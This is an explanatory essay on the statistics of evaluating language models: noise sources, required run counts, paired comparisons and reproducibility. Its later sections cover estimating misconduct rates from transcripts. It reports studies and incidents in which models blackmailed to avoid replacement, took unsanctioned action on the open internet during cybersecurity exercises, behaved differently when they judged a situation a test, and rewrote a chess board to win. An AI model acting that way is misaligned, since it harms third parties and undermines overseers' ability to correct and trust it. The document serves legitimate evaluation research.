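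Repeating a run shrinks only the second term. In an example with 500 questions, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, which gives V_question = 1/12 and V_draw = 1/6. Differences in wording alone give the score a standard deviation of 2 points, and differences in setup alone give it one of 0.5 points. The table gives the variances in squared points.

| Source | One run | Ten runs, one wording | Ten runs, ten wordings |
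|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Random draws | 3.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Setup | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wording | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 3.0 points | 2.5 points | 1.6 points |

Ten runs with the same wording help only a little, while ten runs with a different wording each time nearly halve the standard deviation. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient, where 1 is perfect, only from 0.347 to 0.365.

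A prompt wording that shifts every model's score equally doesn't affect a comparison between them. Didenko and colleagues asked twenty models to choose between two defensible courses of action. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across topics, roles and languages, even when their scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. But using the same wording for every model doesn't help if it hurts only one model's performance, as the JSON instruction did to Phi-4 in Mehta's tests of output formats.

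Numerical differences can enter the formula in two places. Rounding that changes with the batch flips tokens on scattered questions, so it acts like an extra random draw and averages out over runs. An engine's default logit processing may shift the score in the same direction every time, and repeating the run doesn't remove that shift.

Most of the variation in the sampled AIME'24 scores of Yuan and colleagues seems to come from random sampling. With 16 answers per problem, the standard deviation across six combinations of GPU count and batch size was 0.88 points, averaged over their four models and three number formats. With 64 answers, it was 0.42. Quadrupling the number of answers should halve the spread caused by random sampling, but it would not shrink a fixed effect of the hardware.

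The setup can matter much more for agents because it includes the computer they work on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes runs of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with six limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one, which killed any task's container that exceeded the recommended resources.

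Giving the agent up to three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed through infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, and the score changed no more than chance would explain. With even more resources, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but the score rose by almost 4. The agent could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large libraries, which made the benchmark easier. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

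### How many runs a comparison needs

Across 60,000 coding runs, Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points between identical runs. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5, or about 2.1 points. With that much variation, a system that is truly 2 points better than another will score lower about 17% of the time if a developer runs each once.

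The number of runs R of each system that will reliably detect a true gain of Δ is

R = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of single-run scores. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, which statisticians call 80% power. For σ = 1.5 and Δ = 2, the formula gives 8.8, so the developer needs 9 runs of each system.

With 9 runs each, the standard error of the difference (its standard deviation across repeats of the whole experiment) is 0.71 points. The developer accepts a gain only if it exceeds 1.96 × 0.71, or 1.4 points, and would detect a true 2-point gain in about 80% of experiments. With one run each, the threshold is 4.2 points, and the developer would detect the same gain about 16% of the time.

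The table shows the runs that Bjarnason and colleagues calculate for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they observed.

| True gain | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These numbers depend on the estimate of σ. Ten runs typically give a standard deviation that is off by about a quarter, and detecting a 2-point gain would take 6 runs if the true value were 1.15 instead of 1.5, or 14 if it were 1.85. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes a better estimate from the same data. The evaluator calculates how much the answers to each question vary between runs, then averages over questions, instead of comparing the runs' final scores. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and 5 runs, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times smaller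 than that of the estimate from final scores.

Each run must also be a complete, independent attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake in which software counts the unit tests of a single submission as separate attempts. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, although the agent tried once and failed.

### Comparing systems question by question

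The 9 runs are enough to show that one system beats another on those 500 tasks. Every run used the same tasks, so the 1.5 points don't include variation from the choice of tasks. To claim that the system is better at repairing software in general, a developer has to account for that variation too, and pairing the two systems' results by task can remove much of it.

In a paired comparison, the evaluator takes the difference between the two systems' scores on each question and averages the differences. A hard question lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels. Miller gives the variance of the average difference, which for R runs of each system is

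[V_question(A) + V_question(B) − 2 · Cov(x_A, x_B)] / N + [V_draw(A) + V_draw(B)] / (N · R)

The covariance is large when the same questions are hard for both systems. It appears only in the first term, because the random variation in one system's answers to a question is independent of the other's. Pairing therefore doesn't reduce the number of runs below 9, since that number depends only on this random variation.

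DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, for example, scored 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. For right-or-wrong scores, V_question and V_draw add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average score, which is 0.226 here. A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks means that V_draw is 0.113, which leaves 0.113 for V_question. The table shows what this implies for two such systems. The last column is the smallest true gain that 9 runs of each would detect 80% of the time.

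| Comparison | Standard error, 1 run each | Standard error, 9 runs each | Detectable gain, 9 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each system gets different tasks | 3.0 | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| Same tasks, correlation of 0.5 between the systems' chances | 2.6 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Same tasks, correlation of 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Claim covers only these 500 tasks | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

If the correlation is below about 0.89, the evaluator needs more tasks, because no number of runs will give 80% power to detect a 2-point gain.

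Real systems seem to be strongly correlated. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, random draws usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the standard error from random draws. At that ratio, about 12 runs of each system would support the broader claim.

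Wang also analysed those two versions in three ways. Without pairing, the difference looked meaningless. Pairing the results by question gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Pairing and also averaging over five successive stages of training gave a difference of 3.5 standard errors.

HumanEval has only 164 questions. Wang estimates that without pairing or repeated answers, a model scoring around 50% on it must beat another by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Using either method alone lowers the threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to 2 to 4.

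An evaluator who counts repeated answers as separate questions can also underestimate the standard error. In the example above, 9 runs of 500 tasks give 4,500 answers. Treating them as independent questions gives a standard error of 0.7 points for one system's score, but the correct figure for tasks of that kind is 1.6.

Related questions cause a similar error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may miss several questions about it. Miller found that the standard error on DROP was 1.34 when he allowed for this and 0.44 when he didn't. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 projects, so the first three rows of the table are probably too optimistic.

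Miller concludes that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions. He calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions if the evaluator can entirely remove the randomness from sampling answers. That figure mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference. His own assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to 727. But with one sampled answer per question, the same assumptions require about 3,600 questions.

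### The argument about temperature 0

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to avoid random draws, unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question on a true/false test correctly. Sampling gives a score of about 60%, but at temperature 0 the model always picks the more likely answer and scores 100%.

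In Miller's first example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model correctly answers every question whose chance is above one half and misses every question whose chance is below it. In the second example, the chances run from 1/3 to 1. The table adds the draw variance, which Miller doesn't give for the second example.

| | V_question | V_draw | Sum | Expected score |
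|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example, T = 1 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 50% |
| First example, T = 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 50% |
| Second example, T = 1 | 0.037 | 0.185 | 0.222 | 66.7% |
| Second example, T = 0 | 0.188 | 0 | 0.188 | 75% |

Miller lists the share of correct answers in the last row as 1/4, but his average of 3/4 is right, because three quarters of the range from 1/3 to 1 is above one half.

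In these calculations, a single run is no noisier at temperature 0 than at temperature 1, but repeating it at temperature 0 does not reduce the noise. At temperature 1, ten answers per question reduce the total in the first example from 0.25 to 0.10, while at temperature 0 it stays at 0.25. The second example also has a bias of 8 points, which more data would not remove.

On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found about the same total noise at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but it came mostly from the choice of questions at 0.2 and from random sampling of answers at 0.8. Temperature 0 can also bias scores downward, as with DeepSWE-preview, which scored 11 to 15 points lower at that setting.

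Like Miller, Yuan and colleagues prefer to average several sampled answers. For a single greedy run, they recommend FP32, which on MATH500 reduced the standard deviation of greedy accuracy across twelve configurations from 1.04 points to 0.12 for the DeepSeek-Qwen model they tested.

The main disagreement is about how to use limited compute. Because FP32 doubles the running time, one greedy run in FP32 takes about as long as two sampled runs in BF16. In Miller's first example, two sampled runs have a third less variance than one, and they estimate the accuracy that users of the sampled model will get. The FP32 run is better when another lab needs to check the exact score, or when users will run the model greedily.

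When the answer is a single token, Miller recommends using the model's probability for the correct token as the score. The evaluator then doesn't need to sample answers or change the temperature. This doesn't work when the model reasons before it answers.

### Repeating a run and repeating a finding

Suppose a laboratory reports that system A beats system B by 2 points. A second laboratory could repeat the run bit for bit, producing the same text. That would show that the first laboratory reported its run correctly, but it would also reproduce any luck in the run. If the second laboratory instead used new seeds, other GPUs and a reworded prompt, none of its texts would match, but a win for A by about 2 points would be much better evidence that A is the stronger system.

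Exact repetition needs a far longer record. The earlier experiments on hardware, engines and templates indicate what it has to contain.

| What to record | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Model version and number format | A hosted model may change under the same name, and BF16 and FP16 give different texts |
| GPU type and number, inference engine and its version | The order of addition changes |
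| Batch size, or the use of a deterministic mode | Other requests change the rounding |
| The full prompt as the model receives it, in tokens | The template may insert a new date |
| Temperature, other sampling settings, length limit and seeds | The draws differ, or answers stop at different points |
| For agents, the scaffold, tools, time limits and computing resources | The agent faces an easier or harder task |
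| Grading program and the result on each question | Nobody can check the grading or make a paired comparison |

Jiang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten coding tasks under two agent names, with eight attempts per task. They changed only the name in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. The score was 0.988 under one name and 0.793 under the other. The gap amounts to about two tasks, so it may not appear in a larger test, but a report that gave only the model's name would hide it.

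Anthropic recommends specifying both each task's guaranteed computing resources and the higher limit at which the system kills its container. If the two are equal, a brief spike in memory use can kill the container.

Customers of a hosted model usually can't fill in the rows on hardware and batches, but they can record the rest and spread their runs over time. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, perhaps because responses slow down when traffic is heavy, though it hasn't measured this formally. The company suggests running public coding benchmarks at several times and on several days.

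### How evaluators report uncertainty in 2026

According to Bjarnason and colleagues, most papers on agents still report a score from one run per task. When evaluators do give error bars, these can reflect different sources of variation. Wang criticises the 2026 Terminal-Bench paper for basing its error bars only on variation between runs, which ignores the choice of tasks.

The difference is large because the benchmark has fewer than 100 tasks. Wang finds that a beta distribution for which V_question and V_draw are equal describes question difficulty well on many benchmarks. Under that distribution, a system that scores 65% on 100 tasks over five runs would have a 95% interval of about ±3 points from run-to-run variation alone, and about ±7 points with the choice of tasks included. The narrower interval is valid for the system's performance on those 100 tasks, although Wang calls it incorrect.

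In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the questions in the benchmark "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider set of similar questions "generalized accuracy". According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the publication, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual confidence interval, calculated from the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √N, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

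Neither interval covers differences in setup. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of gaps below 3 points on agent leaderboards until the evaluators document and match their configurations. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since adopted Anthropic's method. Its developers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose resource limits that didn't affect the results. This reduced timeouts and errors compared with version 3.0.

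NIST also recommends a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability. If its assumptions hold, this model gives narrower intervals, and it separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. NIST applied it to 22 models. A set of these models averaged about 83% on two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one about reading tables and the other about spotting invalid arguments. The table questions differed more in difficulty, but the models answered each one more consistently from run to run. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore favour new questions on the table task and repeated runs on the other.

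## What one transcript shows about a model's dispositions

Evaluators also want to know how models behave, for example whether a model deceives people or breaks rules to finish a task. The evidence is often a single transcript in which it did. The model could have written many other transcripts, so what this one shows depends on how often the others would contain the same behavior and on why someone picked it.

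### Rates over a range of situations

A disposition is how likely a model is to behave in a given way across a stated range of situations. If p(x) is the probability of the behaviour in situation x, the disposition is

D = average of p(x) over all situations in the range

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call p(x) the elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query and counting how many show the behaviour.

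The choice of range can greatly change the result. Anthropic investigated four incidents, across seven runs, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The evaluators had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake left it open. Anthropic later rebuilt one of the exercises as a simulation and tested several models on it.

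| Range of situations | How often a model did something of this kind |
|---|---|
| All 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's widest search, many unrelated to cybersecurity | 7 runs, or 1 in 69 million |
| About 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet | 6 runs, or 1 in 24,000 |
| The simulated exercise, Claude Mythos 5 | About 80% |
| The simulated exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | About 30% |

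The first two rows combine several models, and the search may have missed cases, but the gap between the first and third rows is far too large for these problems to explain. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no occasion to do anything of the kind.

An average can also hide where the behaviour occurs. Suppose model A misbehaves 96% of the time in one situation out of 1,000 and never in the others, while model B misbehaves 0.096% of the time in every situation. Both have the same D. A developer could find A's problem by running each situation a few times and then fix A's behaviour in that one situation, but B's misbehaviour isn't concentrated in any situation.

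### How somebody chose the transcript

Suppose a model misbehaves in either 50% or 1% of its runs, and you read one run chosen at random. If the model misbehaves in that run, the result is 50 times as likely under the 50% rate as under the 1% rate (0.5 / 0.01). A reader who had thought the 1% rate 50 times as likely as the 50% rate should now think the two equally likely.

Now suppose a researcher ran the model 1,000 times and published the worst transcript. At a 50% rate, the 1,000 runs are certain for practical purposes to include a case of misconduct. At a 1% rate, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%. The transcript hardly favours either rate. For two possible rates a and b, a case picked from N runs favours a over b by

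[1 − (1 − a)ᴺ] / [1 − (1 − b)ᴺ]

| Runs to pick from | Support for 50% over 1% | Support for 50% over 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 to 1 | 5,000 to 1 |
| 10 | 10 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.6 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 10.5 to 1 |

The last column shows that a hand-picked transcript still gives some evidence about how often a behavior occurs. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a researcher would usually find no case in 1,000 runs, so finding one counts against rates that low. But a reader can only make this calculation if the researcher reports the number of runs.

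Researchers select situations as well as transcripts. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on 14 recent models from six developers and says the results show what appears when its researchers "actively look for" serious misconduct. This is a sensible way to find problems, but the resulting rates apply to situations chosen because they produce misconduct, much as accuracy measured with the worst of many prompt formats is unusually low.

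### No cases in 100 runs, and ten in 122

A model can pass every run of a test and still misbehave occasionally. If it misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in 100 independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is 3.0%, so 100 clean runs can't rule out rates below about 3% with 95% confidence. For n clean runs, the limit is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs.

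The uncertainty is also wide when a test does find cases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs (8.2%) took unsanctioned action on the open internet, directed at real people or organisations. AISI found no resulting harm. The 95% interval for the rate of such runs is roughly 4% to 14%.

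That interval assumes 122 independent runs of one model, but AISI tested seven models. AISI gives the number of runs for two of them, and the other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 7% |

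The pooled figure of 8.2% does not describe any one of these models, and it would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often. The last row has the same problem because it pools five models with about nine runs each. A model with no cases in nine runs could still have a rate as high as 28%.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts and materials that it had left behind. Didenko and colleagues cite a formula from survey research, by Kish, for samples that come in related groups. If n runs come in groups of m, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the runs are worth only

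n / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones. Suppose the 43 Mythos 5 runs came in groups of about four with a correlation of 0.5. They would be worth about 17 independent runs, and the interval would widen to between 8% and 44%. These group sizes and correlations are invented, since AISI's public summary doesn't give them.

The formula also doesn't account for how finding another agent's messages changes an agent's situation. If messages encourage misconduct, agents that can reach one another will have a higher rate of it than an agent working alone, and running the shared test more times won't measure the lone agent's rate.

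AISI writes that it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is" in other contexts. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. In several runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

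### Rates that move with the scenario

The best-known rates of misconduct come from simulated workplaces. In 2025, Anthropic gave models harmless business goals at invented companies, then tested whether they would act against the company when it planned to replace them or changed direction. In one scenario, the model could prevent its replacement only by threatening to reveal an employee's affair. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

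The 79% that Fortune calls the lowest rate is the lowest only among the models it names. Anthropic tested 16 models, according to Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, and the chart he reproduces shows five. Anthropic also built the scenario to leave the model with two real options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. So 96% is an estimate of p(x) for one unusual x, and it is weak evidence about D for office work, where an assistant nearly always has other choices.

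According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, many models still chose blackmail in a version of the scenario where the company was replacing them for performance reasons and their goals didn't conflict with its own. This is evidence that goal conflict wasn't the only cause of the misconduct.

Anthropic also told Claude to assess whether it was in a test before acting. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. By contrast, in the simulated cybersecurity exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated.

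These findings are compatible because the models and tasks differ. An agent given a hacking exercise has a reason to go ahead if it believes the target is fake, while a model that believes it is in an ethics test has a reason to behave well. But an evaluator who knew only one of the results would probably mispredict the other. In the 2025 test, the model itself chose whether to call the situation real, so whatever led it to do so may also have led it to misbehave.

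The position of a sentence in a transcript can matter as much as its content. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident from points near harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

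Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent actions make it more likely to keep acting the same way. A test that puts the rule in the latest message could therefore make the model look far more obedient than it would be an hour into a task.

Rates also matter when the wording stays the same and only the random draw changes. Jones and colleagues found that a model that usually refuses a request can still give useful harmful instructions if it is sampled enough times. For many requests, the probability of getting such an answer was above zero but below 1%. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, a test with one sample will nearly always record a refusal, but someone who sends the request 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

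### Resampling before explaining an action

A transcript of a reasoning model often includes a reason for what the model did. In the workplace scenario, a model may write that its survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations and then threaten the employee. That stated reason doesn't by itself show that a drive for self-preservation caused the threat.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this by resampling, as in the work on forking tokens. They adapted Anthropic's scenario for four open reasoning models, collected 20 transcripts per model that ended in blackmail, and generated 100 continuations from each sentence of the reasoning. A language model sorted the outcomes into six types, from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown.

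A model may return to an idea after its removal, so Macar and colleagues removed each sentence's idea repeatedly and counted how many removals it took before the idea stopped reappearing. They call this count the sentence's resilience. They then measured the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes with the sentence and the distribution in continuations where its idea never reappeared.

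Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove in all four models, taking about one to four attempts. Their effect on the answers was small, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. If 80% of answers contained blackmail, a KL divergence of 0.003 would correspond to a change of about 3 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

The result for plans may be partly built into the method, which keeps only the continuations in which the plan never reappears. A continuation that never mentions writing a threatening email is unlikely to end with one. The result for self-preservation doesn't have this problem, because removing the idea left the outcomes almost unchanged. But it is still limited evidence. The prompt describes the coming shutdown, so the model could respond to the threat without writing a sentence about survival. Macar and colleagues call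 it a null finding and don't claim that self-preservation plays no part inside the models.

They also compared ways of changing a model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail, and sentences copied from other transcripts had almost none either. Sentences with the same meanings had larger effects when the model itself had produced them at that point, and some reduced the rate to zero. The model seems to ignore or quickly overwrite text that doesn't fit what came before. An evaluator who tested only a handwritten sentence might therefore wrongly conclude that doubt makes no difference.

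Anthropic first said in July 2026 that the models in its incidents attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as the models had repeatedly stated in their reasoning. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said it believed.

Anthropic replayed one decision point with added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that it was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The stated belief therefore had little to do with whether the model went ahead, although a line stating outright that the target was on the public internet did stop it from using its original route.

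In another incident, an internal research model recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. The original transcript alone would wrongly suggest that the model usually stops once it recognises that the systems are real.

As Anthropic points out, the 5.5% figure leaves it uncertain how often the model would stop over a longer run. If the model had a 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, 43% of runs would stop within 100 actions. If runs that continue past the first ten actions rarely stop later, the share would stay near 5.5%. Replays of ten actions can't distinguish these cases. They also start from a transcript that already contains harmful actions, so they measure whether the model would stop, not how often it would have reached that point.

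Some dispositions can't be seen in any single transcript. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, showing it the same résumé under names that suggest different ethnicities and genders. They chose eight résumés on which the model's answers varied, averaging 46% yes. A typical rejection gave a plausible reason, that the candidate was overqualified, and the reasoning in such tests almost never mentions ethnicity or gender. But sentences that lowered a candidate's chances tended to appear more often for some names than for others. In a statistical model, the kinds of sentence that appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women's and White men's names.

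A hint can influence a model's reasoning gradually. Researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a remark that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They took 40 pieces of reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the professor, cut each one off after every sentence in turn, and had the model continue from there without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they kept more of the text, usually with no sudden jump. The word "Wait", which such models often use when they start to correct themselves, appeared 30% less often when the hint was there. A reader probably wouldn't find a single sentence in one of these texts that contains the deception.

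### The argument over anecdotes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that research on AI scheming relies too heavily on striking examples. Scheming here means that a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. The paper, by researchers at AISI, compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words. They didn't count how often she made meaningless combinations. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every interaction between a chimpanzee named Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see, and funding for the field collapsed.

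Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in an often-repeated story about GPT-4, which is said to have hired a worker online and lied to him to get past a test that screens out bots. A researcher had suggested the hiring website and operated it for the model, which couldn't browse. The prompts aren't public, so outsiders can't check what else the researcher suggested.

Counting how often a behavior occurs doesn't help if the behavior is defined too broadly. In a study of models that played chess against a strong program, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept this as evidence of cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and a model that is bad at chess makes those too.

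Researchers should report how often a behaviour occurred and under what conditions, and include a control. For example, if a model sometimes resists being shut down after receiving two contradictory instructions, they should test whether it also wavers over a trivial choice, such as between two desserts. A tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or may have misjudged it, and only a pattern over many points can show which.

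A common reply is that rare acts matter when a model runs often. Jones and colleagues note that deployed models answer billions of queries a day. At a rate of one in a million, a billion queries would produce about 1,000 cases, while a test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly produce none. On this view, testers should look for the kind of transcript that takes a hard search to find. Summerfield and colleagues answer that an example nobody has repeated could reflect either a lasting tendency or an accident. That is right, but an accident still does harm if it happens 1,000 times a day.

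Another reply is that an existence proof can be enough to act on. Suppose a safeguard costs $100,000 a year, an incident would cost $1 million, and the model does 10,000 runs a year. The safeguard pays for itself if the rate is above

100,000 / (1,000,000 × 10,000) = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000 runs. At a rate that low, a researcher who ran the model 1,000 times would have only a 1% chance of finding a case. So even a transcript picked as the worst of 1,000 is good evidence that the safeguard is worth buying.

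Summerfield and colleagues object that people shouldn't lower their standard of evidence because the stakes are high. The calculation is consistent with this, since the stakes change how common a behaviour must be before it makes sense to act, but not the estimate of how common it is. AISI itself acted this way a year later, when it began building tighter network controls and live monitoring after its incident, although it said it didn't know how common the behaviour was. But a claim that a model usually schemes, or schemes more than another model, needs counts and controls.

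They also argue that a model that can cause harm but has no tendency to do so poses a different order of risk, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. The reminders in the Mythos 5 replays only partly support this. The model nearly always obeyed the latest message, but after three turns it stopped less than half the time.

Researchers can also estimate rare rates without waiting for rare events. Jones and colleagues measured the elicitation probability of each query in a small test, then studied how the highest one grows as the number of queries n increases. They define a score

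ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and find that the score of the riskiest query rises by a roughly constant amount each time n grows tenfold. Put another way, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor. They fit a line through the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 0.0001% and the riskiest of 1,000 has 0.01%. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by two thirds.

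| Queries | Highest probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Sampling each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have missed the behaviour. The extrapolation predicts that a million queries would include one that produces it about once in 15 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts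 were far off.

The method needs the probability of a behaviour. For most of these tests, the researchers used the probability of a single harmful text, which a program can compute directly. A long agent run has no such text, so measuring its small probabilities would take many runs. The forecast also assumes that queries in deployment are the same kind as those in the test. An extrapolation from ordinary office emails would not have predicted what AISI's agents did in a misconfigured exercise with open internet access.

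### Whether a model has a character

If a short reminder can cut misconduct from 100% of replays to 10%, it may seem wrong to say that a model has a character. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to actors. An actor can play a gangster convincingly without showing what he believes or how he behaves offstage. In their view, a model that can take on many roles has no single identity behind them, so words such as "pretending" may not apply.

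Didenko and colleagues cite a study that compared models' answers to a questionnaire about values with what the same models wrote when they completed everyday scenarios. The median correlation was 0.04. Another study they cite found correlations below 0.3 between the values models expressed and their behaviour in a donation task. A model's description of itself therefore seems to be a poor guide to how it behaves.

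But differences between models can persist while the rates change, as the stable rankings in Didenko and colleagues' tests showed. They also cite Trhlik and colleagues (2026), who classified the emotions and personality traits in text from nine models in five settings. Agreement between the five rankings of the models averaged 0.66, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). It ranged from 0.36 to 0.90 across individual traits, so the rankings were much more consistent for some traits than for others.

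The cybersecurity tests suggest a stable difference of this kind. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned action at AISI, and in Anthropic's simulations it was the most likely of the tested models to act against outside parties or leave its test environment. Its rate was 21% in one setting and about 80% in another, but it was the highest in both. If AISI's runs had been independent, a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the agents used one another's materials, so AISI's evidence is weaker than that figure implies, and Anthropic's simulations are better support for a stable difference.

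Although tiny changes can alter what a model writes, a description like "this model is reckless" is still useful if it predicts how the model will rank or behave in untested situations. For Mythos 5, the evidence supports that prediction in cybersecurity exercises with a difficult goal and unclear limits. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack, but nine runs of an attack exercise can't show whether that is true.
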